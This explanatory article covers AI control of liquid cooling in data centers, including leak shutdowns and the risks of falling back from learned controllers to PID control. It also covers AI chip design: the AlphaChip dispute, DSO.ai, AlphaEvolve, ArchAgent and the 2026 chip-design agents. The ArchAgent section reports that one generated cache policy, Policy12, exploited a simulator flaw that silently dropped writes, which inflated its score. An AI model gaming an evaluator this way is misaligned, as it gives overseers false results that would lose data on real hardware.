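The guide lists no human step for the largest leaks, where a delay would do the most damage. People make the main decision beforehand, when they configure a site's policies, and they still have to find and repair the leak afterwards. According to the machine-generated summary on NVIDIA's post, a policy can depend on where the leak is and how many devices it affects, and templates range from one device to a whole building. These policies are fixed rules, not learned models, but they would still count as roughly L3 on Google's scale because the software acts without asking for approval.

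For racks and rows, the guide lists the power cut before the valves or the coolant unit. If the valves closed while a 118 kW rack was still running, the rack would start to overheat at the rates worked out above.

Part of the response still works if the link between the two systems fails. Mission Control can cut the output of a rack's power supplies itself, and the building system can act on leaks that its own sensors detect. But when Mission Control detects the rack leak, the valves close only after its message reaches the building system. The two systems exchange a heartbeat, a regular signal that each is still working, every five seconds by default.

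False alarms can also trigger automatic shutdowns. NVIDIA's *Leak Detection* guide includes a log, apparently from a test cluster, with four alarms of "large" severity that cleared after 37 to 108 seconds. The guide doesn't explain them, so they could have been tests, sensor faults or brief leaks. A technician probably couldn't have reached the rack and assessed the alarm in that time. Sites that don't wait for a person to confirm each alarm will sometimes shut down a healthy machine, but waiting lets real leaks spread. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs, has a white paper on leaks that gives nuisance alarms their own section and separates manual shutoff valves from automatic power cuts.

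### How better control can weaken the fallback

*Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) estimates a chip's temperature as

$$T_{\text{chip}} = T_{\text{supply}} + q\,R_{th}$$

where $T_{\text{supply}}$ is the temperature of the coolant entering the rack, $q$ is the heat from one unit of the rack, and $R_{th}$ measures how strongly the materials between chip and coolant resist the flow of heat. If the load stays the same, water that is one degree warmer makes the chip one degree hotter.

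Phaidra's figures imply that a learned controller can cut a 4 °C overshoot to about 1 °C. A site whose PID controllers held the water at 27 °C, with peaks of 31 °C, could then run it at 30 °C with the same peaks. If the learned controller fails and the PID controllers take over, the next large job pushes the peak to 34 °C. The PID controllers work as well as before, but they can't handle the conditions the site now runs under.

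The warmer water also shortens the time before the chips reach their limit in failures unrelated to the controller. In the earlier example, that time falls from 106 to 85 seconds as the normal margin falls from 15 K to 12 K.

Cooling the water again before switching back takes equipment and electricity that the site may not have. NVIDIA promotes liquid cooling partly because it reduces dependence on chillers. A site built with few chillers might be unable to make colder water on a hot afternoon, and one that has used the saved electricity to run more chips might not have enough power left to cool the water.

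Google avoided much of this problem in 2018 by confining its software to a narrow operating range, which presumably kept the plant close to conditions that the old rules could manage. But Gamble and Gao planned to widen the range as the technology matured, to increase savings. With each extension, returning to the rules would mean a larger change in how the plant ran, unless Google also updated the rules.

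The main objection is that the fallback may be worse at preventing overheating than the learned controller it replaces. *LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) compared controllers on a simulated copy of the Frontier supercomputer's cooling system. Fixed rules kept groups of servers between 20 and 40 °C for 77% of the time, and the best learned controller did so for 96%. The rules came from a guideline not written for data centers, so better rules might narrow the gap. Results also varied widely among learned controllers. One that could not adjust individual valves managed only 65%, and a different training algorithm gave results between 45% and 84%.

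If the best result held on real equipment, it would support both sides. Steadier temperatures make overheating less likely while the controller works, and the gap between 96% and 77% is roughly what staff would give up by returning to the rules. Whether the site becomes safer overall depends on whether it keeps the steadier temperatures as extra margin or uses that margin to run warmer water and more chips.

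### Stepping back safely

In a planned return to the old controls, staff could first move or pause some computing jobs, then lower the water temperature and wait for it to settle. They would then switch one cooling loop at a time to the old controls while the learned controller ran the others.

They would need to cool the water first because fixed rules can be slow to cool it. Under Naug and colleagues' rules, the software updates the water setpoint every two to five minutes. A cabinet that stays above its warning temperature for two minutes counts as two requests for cooling, and each request lowers the setpoint by 0.3 °C. With one such cabinet, the setpoint falls by 0.6 °C per update, so lowering it by the 3 °C in the earlier example takes five updates, or 10 to 25 minutes. The setpoint falls faster if many cabinets overheat at once. Staff can wait that long on a quiet night, but perhaps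 not if the controller fails just as a large training job starts.

Gamble and Gao say control passes "seamlessly" to the on-site rules, but they don't describe rehearsing the handover. The closest thing to a rehearsal is the alternate-day experiment in two commercial buildings, where the chiller plants returned to their old controls dozens of times. But those switches were scheduled, and the buildings had no racks that could overheat in two minutes. There seems to be no public account of a data center operator rehearsing the handover at full load with the water already warm.

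Researchers have given more attention to the opposite step, handing control to the AI. Naug and colleagues propose four phases:

1. Engineers train the controller in simulation and write guardrails that stop it from breaking temperature or power limits.
2. They test it on a small physical cooling system.
3. The controller runs in shadow mode at a real data center. It receives live sensor data and computes decisions, but the software only logs them for comparison with those of the existing controls.
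4. The controller takes over a limited, non-critical part of the cooling under supervision, and gets more only if that goes well.

This is a plan, and the results in *LC-Opt* come from the first phase. In shadow mode, staff can catch absurd decisions at no risk, but the old controls still run the plant, so nobody can observe the effects of the new controller's choices until the fourth phase.

The same method could test the fallback. After the handover, a site could keep its old rules running in shadow mode and log the settings they would produce. If those settings began to include much colder water than the plant was using, staff would know that switching back would require a larger change in operation.

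A digital twin could go further, because it can estimate what would happen after a switch. Zhang and colleagues also use theirs to move unsafe actions to the nearest safe setting, and they keep conservative strategies in reserve that the reviewing expert can choose instead. Their 4.09% energy saving came from the twin, which they calibrated to a real site, so it doesn't show that the reserve strategies work on live equipment. Having an expert review every action would also bring back the effort that Google's operators wanted to avoid. But the twin already runs conventional rules as a benchmark, so an operator could start those rules in the twin from the current water temperature and load every week and check whether the rules stay within limits.

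A site could also replace the old fallback with a simpler version of the learned controller that can run at the same warm temperatures. Naug and colleagues fitted decision trees, which are branching sets of if-then rules, to the behaviour of their trained controllers. Engineers can follow any single decision through such a tree, although the cooling-tower tree has 1,695 nodes. The temperature settings from the tree for the coolant distribution units differed from the original controller's by 4.36 °C on average. Naug and colleagues call that error reasonably low, but it is larger than the 3 °C that the site in the earlier example gained by running warmer water.

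## Placing chip blocks by reinforcement learning

Engineers can check a chip layout produced by software long before a factory makes the chip, whereas a cooling controller's mistake can damage running hardware within minutes. The best-known example of layout software is a reinforcement learning system that Google described in 2021 and named AlphaChip in 2024. Google says it has used the system's layouts in several generations of its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether the system beats human designers or older software.

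### The floorplanning problem

Engineers divide a large chip into dozens of blocks, such as a memory controller or a computing core, and lay out each one separately. A block contains macros (large ready-made components, usually memory arrays) and standard cells (tiny logic gates). One block can have a few hundred macros and millions of standard cells. A file called the netlist records which of these components the wires must connect. Floorplanning means deciding where the large components go. The dispute over AlphaChip concerns the macros inside each block.

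A good floorplan keeps the wires short, because long wires use more power and delay signals. It also leaves enough space to route the wires and avoids packing components too tightly. These aims conflict, since placing components closer together shortens the wires but leaves less space to route them.

*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021), the *Nature* paper that introduced Google's method, illustrates the scale of the problem with 1,000 items and 1,000 grid positions. These can be arranged in 1,000 factorial ways, a number with more than 2,500 digits, while the game of Go has about 10<sup>360</sup> possible positions. The problem is hard because no simple rule determines where a macro belongs. The number of arrangements alone doesn't make it hard, since 1,000 numbers also have 1,000 factorial possible orders and a computer sorts them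 instantly. Moving a macro changes the wires to everything connected to it, and commercial design software can take up to 72 hours to evaluate the result. Standard cells are easier to place because software can treat each one as a point with no area.

### Estimating wire length, and the reward

Nobody knows the exact route of each wire until the components are in place, so placement software uses an estimate called half-perimeter wirelength. It draws the smallest rectangle that contains all the pins a wire must connect, then adds the rectangle's width and height:

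$$\text{HPWL} = (\max x - \min x) + (\max y - \min y)$$

Suppose a wire must connect three pins at (1, 1), (4, 2) and (2, 5). The smallest rectangle containing them is 3 wide and 4 high, so the estimated wire length is 3 + 4 = 7. Wires on a chip run horizontally and vertically, and a wire that branches at (2, 2) would have exactly this length, since that point is 2 units from the first pin, 2 from the second and 3 from the third. Moving the third pin down to (2, 3) would cut the estimate to 5. With more pins, even the shortest wire can be longer than the estimate, and so can any wire that detours around a crowded area. Mirhoseini and colleagues count grid cells, which adds one in each direction, and scale the estimate up for wires with many pins.

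The estimates for all the wires go into the reward, the score that the system learns to raise:

$$R = -(W + \lambda C + \gamma D)$$

$W$ is the total estimated wirelength, $C$ is congestion averaged over the most congested tenth of the grid, and $D$ is density. The weights $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set how much congestion and density count against a layout, and both were 0.01 in the *Nature* experiments. Because of the minus sign, layouts with shorter wires and less crowding get higher rewards.

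Mirhoseini and colleagues omitted power and timing (whether signals arrive before the chip's clock needs them) from the formula because the system needs tens of thousands of scored layouts to learn from. At 72 hours each, 10,000 full evaluations in a row would take about 82 years, while the formula scores a layout in a fraction of a second. They assumed that wirelength could stand in for power and timing, and this assumption became one of the main points of the dispute.

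### How the system builds a layout

1. Commercial software turns the engineers' code for the block (register-transfer level code, or RTL, which describes what the circuits do) into a netlist.
2. A partitioning program groups the millions of standard cells into a few thousand clusters.
3. A neural network reads the block as a graph, in which macros and clusters are nodes and the connections between them are edges. It produces a list of numbers for each node that captures its size, type and links.
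4. The system lays a grid over the block, with about 30 rows and 30 columns on average, and places the macros one at a time, largest first. A second network gives every grid cell a probability. Software rules out the cells where the macro would overlap another or push density above 60%, then picks one of the rest at random according to those probabilities.
5. After the last macro, the software places the clusters by a method that Google Research's *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares to a system of springs. Connections pull clusters together, and a repulsive force separates those that overlap.
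6. The software calculates the reward, which is zero until this point, and adjusts the networks so that choices that led to a good score become more likely. Then it starts again with an empty grid.

The system can learn to place a single block from scratch, but Mirhoseini and colleagues first pre-trained it for 48 hours on 20 TPU blocks. They then continued the training on each new block for up to six hours, using 16 GPUs and 160 CPUs. On Ariane, an open-source processor design, the pre-trained system reached a good layout more than 30 hours sooner than one that started from scratch. Pre-training on 20 blocks also worked better than pre-training on two or five. The "under six hours" figure for producing a layout excludes the 48 hours of pre-training, though a company can spread that time over many blocks.

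People and other software still do most of the design work. Engineers decide what the chip should do, write the RTL, and fix the block's dimensions and the connections at its edges. After the system has placed the macros, a commercial tool places the standard cells. For the TPU in the 2021 paper, Google then sent the design to a third party, which routed the wires in detail and built the network that distributes the clock signal. The learned system replaces a process in which a designer moves macros by hand, waits for an evaluation, and either tries again or asks the RTL engineers to change the code. Mirhoseini and colleagues say that process can take months.

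### The results Google published

Mirhoseini and colleagues compared three layouts for each of five TPU blocks: one by their learned system, one by the TPU design team, and one by RePlAce, a placement program from the University of California, San Diego (UCSD). Compared with the design team's layouts, the learned system's had a smaller worst timing miss on all five blocks, but larger total timing misses on three. Their wires were up to 6% shorter on three blocks and slightly longer on two, and they used less power on three. The paper's description of its layouts as "superior or comparable" to human work is fair for these results.

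RePlAce produced shorter wires than the learned system on three of the five blocks, but Mirhoseini and colleagues judged three of its layouts unusable because they missed timing or congestion limits. They also tested simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that makes random changes to a layout, such as swapping two macros, and keeps every change that improves it. To avoid getting stuck at a layout that no single change would improve, it also keeps some changes that make the layout worse, but fewer over time. Annealing's layouts had 14.4% more estimated wire length and 24.1% more congestion than the learned system's, but the paper gives no final power or timing figures for them.

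Slides by Goldie and Mirhoseini, the two lead researchers, describe a block of the fourth-generation TPU that took a human expert six to eight weeks to lay out. The learned system took 24 hours, and its layout used 2.9% less wire.

### The UCSD reproduction and the *Nature* review

In January 2022 Google released code for the method under the name Circuit Training, without the 20 TPU blocks. Some Google researchers had meanwhile written a paper, *Stronger Baselines*, claiming that properly built annealing outperformed the method. Google declined to publish it. One internal critic sued Google after it fired him, and his court filings alleged fraud in the research. Goldie and Mirhoseini deny any misconduct. They cite a declaration in the same case, according to which he told a Google investigator that he had no evidence for his suspicion.

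Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) at UCSD ran the first detailed outside test. Andrew Kahng had reviewed the *Nature* paper and written an admiring commentary for the journal, but he later retracted the commentary. His team rebuilt the missing parts of the code, with advice from Google engineers, and presented its results in March 2023. Human experts and annealing beat the learned system in most of the cases the team tried.

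The lead researchers objected at once that the UCSD team had skipped pre-training. Communications of the ACM (2023) quotes them as saying that a learning method will "perform worse if it has never seen a chip before". The team replied that it couldn't repeat the pre-training because Google had released neither the blocks nor the code for it. The team could also point to Google's own instructions for Ariane, which said that training from scratch gave results comparable to or better than those in the paper.

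On 20 September 2023 *Nature* added an editor's note to the 2021 paper, telling readers that critics had questioned its performance claims and that the editors were investigating. A year later the journal removed the note and published an addendum by the original researchers. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) quotes a message from a *Nature* editor saying that "there is little that actually needs correcting". The review went in the researchers' favour, but it decided whether the paper should stand and did not independently measure the method's performance. When the addendum appeared, Google adopted the name AlphaChip and released a checkpoint, a saved copy of the network trained on 20 TPU blocks.

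### Markov's critique and the reply

*Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (Markov, 2024) combined the UCSD results with those of *Stronger Baselines* and concluded that readers could have no confidence in the *Nature* paper's main claims. Markov argued that Google had compared its system with a weak version of annealing and had used RePlAce in a way its designers never intended. He also suspected that the pre-training blocks resembled the test blocks, which would make the system look better at unfamiliar designs than it was. Google has not released the blocks, so outsiders can't check this.

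Goldie and colleagues replied that Markov offered no evidence for his accusations of misconduct. They added that he had co-written *Stronger Baselines* without disclosing it in his critique, and that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. Those interests are relevant, as are Google's in its own product and the UCSD group's in RePlAce, but they don't show whose measurements are right.

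Before the learned system ran, Google used commercial software from Synopsys to give every component a rough location, then used those locations to form the clusters. Markov criticized the 2021 paper for not mentioning this. According to him, the UCSD team found that the locations improved key measures by 7 to 10%. Goldie and colleagues replied that the learned system never sees the locations, and that the UCSD test had stacked every component in one spot, which produced useless clusters. In their own test on one TPU block, leaving the locations out slightly improved the estimated wirelength, from 5,176 to 5,133.

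A reader commenting on Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar* pointed out that this block was so sparsely filled that a poor layout might be hard to find. The UCSD team's later work largely resolved the question in Google's favour, though again on a single design. With the newer code, changing or removing the starting positions made little difference, and the run without them used about 5% less wire than the default.

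*That Chip Has Sailed* also lists faults in the 2023 reproduction. Cheng and colleagues reran the study to address them, and a journal accepted the resulting paper, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, in December 2025.

| Objection from Goldie and colleagues | What Cheng and colleagues changed | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | They continued training from Google's checkpoint and also pre-trained networks of their own | The checkpoint had practised on TPU blocks, which may differ from the test designs |
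| 26 processes generating trial layouts instead of 512, and 8 graphics processors instead of 16 | 256 processes, still with 8 graphics processors | They still used half of Google's resources |
| Training stopped before results settled | Twice as many rounds of training, and repeat runs after failures | Some runs still failed |
| Old 45 nm and 12 nm chip processes, when Google designs at 7 nm and below | Tests on two 7 nm versions of the designs | One uses an academic process, and the other lacks the data for a complete layout |

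Cheng and colleagues say no gap remains on any of these points. On compute, they cite a follow-up paper in which the Google researchers recommend 8 graphics processors and say that more processes speed up training without improving the result. This is a reasonable defence, but it doesn't mean they matched the original setup.

### What the released checkpoint achieved

The updated study used three open designs in three manufacturing processes, nine cases in all. Annealing did better than the checkpoint on the learned system's own scoring formula in six cases and used less wire in seven. The checkpoint had smaller total timing misses in six cases according to the study's text, but five according to its results table. A commercial placer from Cadence used the least wire in eight cases, and in one case it used 34% less than the checkpoint.

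Google's one public design, the 7 nm version of Ariane, comes closest to a neutral test. Cheng and colleagues also joined four copies of it into a larger test with 532 macros, because Google had said it used AlphaChip on blocks with more than 500. The wirelength figures below are half-perimeter estimates made after a commercial tool placed the standard cells.

| Method | Wire, 133 macros | Running time | Wire, 532 macros | Running time |
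|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip checkpoint | 0.94 m | 55 hours | 3.89 m | 189 hours |
| Simulated annealing | 0.80 m | 11 hours | 3.42 m | 10 hours |
| Cadence placer | 0.75 m | about 1 minute | 3.05 m | about 5 minutes |
| RePlAce | 0.95 m | about 2 minutes | 3.73 m | about 10 minutes |
| Human | 0.93 m | not given | 3.83 m | not given |

On the smaller design, the checkpoint reached a cost of 0.761, better than the 0.787 calculated from the results Google published with its code, so the UCSD team seems to have run the system properly. Annealing reached a slightly better cost of 0.750, but it used 14% less wire.

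The learned system used far more processors, so the gap in computing resources was wider than the gap in running times. On one of the other designs, the checkpoint used the equivalent of about 21,500 processor-hours, compared with 896 for annealing and under 3 for Cadence. The learned system was also less predictable, because of two Circuit Training runs on the same machine with identical settings, one could produce a good layout while the other failed to learn.

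Pre-training helped on the 532-macro design, where the system failed without it. On the smaller designs, Cheng and colleagues found that it saved little time, whereas Google had reported large savings.

The reward may be the more general problem. Cheng and colleagues tested whether layouts with better rewards also made better chips, using 30 layouts that the system had produced for one design. They measured rank correlation, where 1 means that two measures put the layouts in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The cost formula that determines the reward had a correlation of 0.40 with the length of the finished wires and 0.32 with power, but only 0.05 with the worst timing miss. Goldie and colleagues had answered a similar finding in 2023 by noting that language models also train on a noisy stand-in for what their makers want. They also objected that the UCSD team had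 included only good layouts. That objection applies to the new test too, since correlations usually look weaker within a narrow range. But the last stage of a search is a choice among good layouts, and there the formula gives little help with timing.

### What the evidence supports

Google's best-supported claim is that it uses the layouts in its chips. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* says the system has contributed to every TPU generation since 2020. Goldie and colleagues report that 10 of its layouts were sent for manufacture in TPU v5e, 15 in v5p and 25 in Trillium, plus seven in Axion, a general-purpose processor. These are Google's own figures, and it has not published the total number of blocks in each chip. Markov accepts that Google may use the system, but suggests that it does so on blocks where quality matters little, to support its own technology.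 Goldie and colleagues call this absurd for a multi-billion-dollar project and say it took them a long time to win the TPU team's trust.

A layout's use in a TPU doesn't show that it was the best available, since a company might sensibly accept a layout that is only as good as its designers' work if it is ready weeks earlier. Some descriptions of the work also go well beyond placement. Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, an investor's page about the chip-design company that Goldie and Mirhoseini now run, credits them with using AI "to design four generations of TPUs".

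Whether the system beats human designers depends on the designers and the blocks. Besides the 2021 results, Google ran a blind comparison on 20 TPU blocks in May 2020. The engineer responsible for each block ranked anonymous layouts by their final measurements, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. The learned system came first most often, followed by human designers and then commercial software. Google has not released the layouts. In the UCSD study, experts from IBM Research, ETH Zurich and UCSD spent less than 12 hours on each design and beat the checkpoint on most measures in five of the six cases with the larger designs. Both results could be true if the system does best on blocks like those it was trained on.

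Evidence that Google's method beats other software is weaker. In the blind comparison, it won on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3 against one leading commercial placer, and won on 15, lost on 1 and tied on 4 against another. Licence terms prevent Google from publishing the details. Goldie and colleagues object that critics have compared a 2020 method with commercial software released years later. But Cheng and colleagues tested the 2019 version of Cadence's placer on one 7 nm design, and it used 13% less wire than the checkpoint. On public designs, the released system does worse than older methods that need less computation, and the only evidence of its advantage on TPU blocks comes from Google. Google could narrow the disagreement by releasing one TPU block or publishing its own results on the public designs. When *Communications of the ACM* asked for benchmark results in 2024, the company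 didn't provide any.

### Why engineers can reject a bad layout

The system outputs a file of block positions, and nothing goes to the factory until the whole chip design is finished. Before then, commercial tools place the standard cells, route the wires, and measure timing, power and congestion. These tools don't use the learned system's reward, so they can expose a layout that scored well but works badly. In Google's process, a layout could not meet the later requirements if its worst timing miss was well above 150 picoseconds or its congestion was above 1%, and engineers would have to replace it. The design goes through further checks before engineers approve it for manufacture.

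Engineers can therefore easily meet all four conditions for an override. They can notice a bad layout from the measurements, need no special access to reject it, and have days or weeks to decide. They also have several fallbacks, including a commercial placer that runs in minutes and a designer who works by hand. The arrangement is closest to L2 on Google's autonomy scale, since people still approve the result.

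These checks are better at catching failures than mediocre layouts. A layout with 3% more wire than necessary could meet every limit, and Google would pay for the extra power used by every copy of the chip for as long as it ran. Engineers would discover the waste only if they had another layout to compare it with, and they couldn't move the macros after the chip was manufactured.

Returning to manual placement would also take time. At six to eight weeks per block, as in the example from the slides, the 25 layouts in Trillium would take 150 to 200 weeks of designer time. Google could avoid most of that by switching to annealing or a commercial placer, but how much it would lose by switching depends on who is right in the dispute. If the UCSD results also hold for TPU blocks, Google would lose almost nothing and might even gain.

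## From design-tuning software to agents that design chips

AlphaChip handles one step of chip design, but other AI tools now work on nearly every step. In 2026 several companies reported that their agents had taken a design most of the way from a short description to a working prototype or a finished layout.

### The stages of a chip design

Each stage produces what the next one needs.

| Stage | What it produces | AI tools used there |
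|---|---|---|
| Specification | A description of what the chip must do, with targets for speed, power and cost | Design Conductor, an agent from the startup Verkor, can expand a short request into a detailed specification |
| Architecture | The chip's main parts and the rules they follow | ArchAgent, a research system from Berkeley and Google; agents from the startup Architect Labs |
| RTL | Code that describes the circuits | AlphaEvolve, Google's system for rewriting code; Design Conductor; Architect Labs' agents |
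| Verification | Evidence that the RTL does what the specification requires | Design Conductor; Architect Labs' agents |
| Physical layout | The position of every component and wire | AlphaChip; Synopsys DSO.ai; Cadence Cerebrus; Design Conductor |
| Sign-off | Final checks of timing, power and manufacturing rules, and a decision to go ahead | Conventional checking software; people decide |
| Tape-out | The layout file, which goes to the factory | None |

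Engineers often have to go back a stage. If a layout can't reach its target clock speed, they change the RTL and repeat everything after it. Verkor's paper *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) calls a late change of this kind the most expensive and painful part of the work. It says a leading-edge chip costs well over $400 million and takes 18 to 36 months, even with hundreds of engineers. Verkor has an interest in making conventional chip design look slow, but *Architect Labs raises $24 million to take on Broadcom, Marvell* (Reuters, 2026) also puts the time for a custom chip at roughly two years.

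### Searching the settings of existing software

Layout software has many settings, such as how tightly to pack the standard cells and how much effort to spend on slow signal paths. Twenty settings with four options each would give about 1.1 trillion combinations, and one run on a large block can take days. Engineers traditionally chose settings from experience, looked at the result and tried again.

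Synopsys's DSO.ai and Cadence's Cerebrus automate that cycle with machine learning, including RL. The software picks some combinations, runs the usual layout tools with each one, scores the results and uses the scores to pick the next combinations. Each score combines power, performance and area (PPA). The scores come from the layout tools' own measurements rather than the rough stand-in that AlphaChip learns from, but each trial takes much longer.

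Engineers set everything else beforehand. According to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*, they supply the existing design, the constraints and the targets. The targets determine which results the software prefers. Suppose one run saves 3% of power but adds 4% to the area. The software will prefer that run to the starting point if the engineers count power as twice as important as area, but not if they count the two equally.

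Synopsys has passed 100 production tape-outs with DSO.ai, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*. The article reports that customers including STMicroelectronics and SK hynix more than tripled their productivity and cut power by up to 25%. These figures come from the vendor, and 25% is the best case. Still, the tape-outs give this kind of tool a longer record in real silicon than any of the agents has. Engineers can also easily take the work back by running the same layout software with their own settings.

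### AlphaEvolve's loop

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, searches over programs instead of settings. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A programmer writes instructions for the task, supplies a program to start from, and writes an evaluator, which is code that gives any candidate program a score.
2. The system takes earlier programs from a database and builds prompts from them.
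3. Language models respond with modified code.
4. The system compiles each candidate and runs the evaluator on it.
5. The best correct programs go into the database, and the cycle repeats. The ranking also favours variety, for example in program length, so that the search doesn't settle on one idea too early.

Google has used AlphaEvolve to write a short function for Borg, the software that decides which of its machines runs each job. The function scores how well a job suits a machine. A machine with idle processors but no free memory can't take another job, so better matching can recover capacity. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) repeats Google's figure for the average gain, 0.7% of the company's computing resources, which would equal 7,000 machines in a fleet of a million.

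AlphaEvolve also found redundant logic to remove from the RTL of a TPU arithmetic circuit that engineers had already optimised heavily. The lecture notes don't give the area or power saved. AlphaEvolve improved a routine for training Gemini too. Since versions of Gemini have written AlphaEvolve's code, this is one of the cases where a model family helps to maintain itself.

This search produces ordinary code, which gives staff more control than they have over a neural network. They can read the scheduling function, compare it with the old one and test a single changed line. If the function misbehaves, they can restore the previous version and lose about 0.7% of capacity. But if Google has already filled that capacity with extra jobs, some of them would have to wait after the switch. Similarly, a data center that has warmed its cooling water can't immediately go back to its old controls. Engineers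 can reject a change to a TPU circuit as easily as a change to the code, but only until the factory makes the chip.

### ArchAgent and the 5.3%

A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small and fast memory. When the cache is full, a replacement policy decides what to discard. A common simple policy, least recently used (LRU), discards whatever has gone unused for longest. *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to write better policies as code for ChampSim, a widely used processor simulator. The researchers chose to score each policy by the number of instructions the simulated processor completed per clock cycle. They also limited each policy to 48 kilobytes of storage and told AlphaEvolve's models to write only what hardware could implement.

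The best-known result comes from recordings of 11 Google workloads on four simulated cores. The policy ArchAgent found after two days of search ran them 8.2% faster than LRU. The 5.3% is the gap between that gain and the 2.9% gain from SHiP, the best earlier policy on these recordings. The final test used longer recordings of the same 11 workloads as the search, so the result doesn't show how the policy would do on others. Gupta and colleagues describe this class of workload as previously unexplored, which suggests that nobody had tuned the older policies for it.

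Standard benchmarks that engineers had competed over for years were a harder test. On these, ArchAgent took 18 days to beat the best earlier policy by 0.9%, about the margin by which that policy had beaten its predecessor. None of these policies has been built into a chip. ChampSim doesn't report the chip area, power or clock speed a policy would need, so people had to judge whether each design was practical to build. *ArchAgent v2* (2026) extends the method to prefetching, in which a processor guesses what data a program will need next.

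The models sometimes didn't follow instructions and wrote policies that were hard to understand, with thousands of changed lines. To make the policies readable, the researchers asked for shorter code, lowered the scores of long ones and had a program discard any over the length limit. They couldn't automate the storage check because the amount of physical memory a policy needs isn't obvious from its code, so they did it by hand.

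Policy12, an early policy, also exploited a flaw in the simulator. ChampSim doesn't allow data written by the processor to skip the cache, but compiling the simulator for speed removes the check that enforces this. Policy12 let such writes skip the cache, and the simulator dropped them. This saved the processor a great deal of work, so Policy12 appeared to beat the best earlier policy by 3 to 4%. On a real chip, the program would have lost its data. The search was only raising its score as instructed, and ChampSim can't check whether a computation gives the right answer.

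### What the 2026 agents built

| Design | Who set the goals | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| VerCore, a processor core (Verkor) | Verkor's staff, in 219 words | A layout for an academic 7 nm process, tested in simulation |
| VerTQ, an AI accelerator (Verkor) | Verkor's staff, in about a page | A layout for a programmable chip, tested in simulation |
| Redwood, an AI accelerator (Architect Labs) | Two human architects, who wrote the specification | A version running on a programmable chip |
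| Frostbite, a processor (Architect Labs) | The company's staff, who chose the test programs and scoring criteria | A simulated 7 nm layout |
| Jalapeño, an AI chip (OpenAI) | OpenAI's engineers, who kept control of the architecture | A taped-out chip |

**VerCore.** Krishna and colleagues asked Design Conductor for a simple processor core that handles instructions in five steps, with a target speed of 1.6 GHz. The agent wrote a design proposal, had a second agent review it, and wrote the RTL with a test program for each part. It then ran whole programs on the simulated core and on Spike, a standard simulator of the same instruction set, and investigated every difference. In one case, the core kept executing instructions it should have skipped after a jump. Once the tests passed, the agent changed the RTL to speed up the slowest signal paths and produced a layout. The process took 12 hours.

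The finished core reached 1.48 GHz, and its benchmark score roughly matches that of a low-end Intel laptop chip from 2011. The published area excludes the caches. The paper's title calls the processor "Linux-capable", but the paper describes tests with smaller programs, such as the CoreMark benchmark, and doesn't report starting Linux. The design uses a research model of a manufacturing process that no factory runs. Kundu confirms in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* that nobody had manufactured the core.

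Verkor claims the first complete processor built by an autonomous agent from specification to layout. The novelty is the method, since *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023) had already reported an automatically generated processor that was made in under five hours and ran Linux. That system worked out the logic from examples of inputs and outputs, and the processor was about as fast as an Intel 80486SX, a chip from the early 1990s.

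*Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), published two months after the first paper, reported a much larger design called VerTQ, which speeds up language models by compressing the data they keep in memory while they write a reply. The agent worked for 80 hours and fitted the design to a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Verkor's instructions specified the FPGA, the clock rate and the number formats. The agent tested the design on all 36 layers of a small language model, but with only 64 tokens (pieces of text) of context, because Verkor lacked the servers for longer simulations.

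**Redwood.** Architect Labs says its system turned the two architects' specification into RTL, tests and firmware in under two weeks. *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano* (Buntz, 2026) reports 1.75 times the Jetson's throughput with about 47% less power, or roughly 3.3 times the work per unit of energy. The Nvidia figures are measured, but the Redwood figures are projected for a Samsung process from an FPGA running at 250 MHz. In June 2026 the company expected its AI-generated designs to tape out on leading-edge processes by the end of the year. The Next Web's *Architect Labs raises $24M* noted that nobody had independently verified that claim.

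Architect Labs announced the **Frostbite** processor in November 2026. The company's AI agents designed both its instruction set and its circuits. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports 4.59 times the performance per watt of a conventional core. The figure was 6.02 on the ten programs the agents had used for tuning and 3.83 on the 15 they hadn't. According to Hardwareluxx's *Frostbite*, results on those 15 ranged from 1.15 to 23.12 times. Architect Labs hasn't named the conventional core, apparently for legal reasons, but it is an in-order core, which handles instructions in the order they arrive. The company hasn't yet published a comparison with the more powerful out-of-order designs.

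Some early estimates for Frostbite were far off. ITHome's *美国初创企业公布 AI 自研 CPU 架构 Frostbite，能效是传统处理器的 4.59 倍* reports that the agents' first design document ran to 141 pages, and that the company deleted it after the first RTL because many of its numbers were far from what the hardware could achieve. A fast software model of the chip initially gave power estimates that were wrong by up to about 250%, and the system corrected them to within 5% of measurements on the circuit design. The agents then tried 58 improvements and kept 37, but the clock speed still fell from 800 MHz at an early stage to 500 MHz in the final layout. All these measurements come from design software, so a manufactured chip could perform differently.

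**Jalapeño**, OpenAI's chip, is the strongest case because it went through tape-out. Tom's Hardware reports that the company took nine months from initial design to tape-out and used AI to explore design options, run verification loops and improve arithmetic circuits. Compared with human-designed versions, OpenAI claims gains of 56% for a multiplier, 21% for a unit that multiplies and adds low-precision numbers, and 10% for an accumulator, which keeps running totals. It also reports area savings of 10% and 8% on two larger units. The report describes the circuit gains only as PPA improvements, so it isn't clear whether each one concerns power, speed or area. It's also unclear how much time AI saved, since nobody has published how long the same team would have taken without it.

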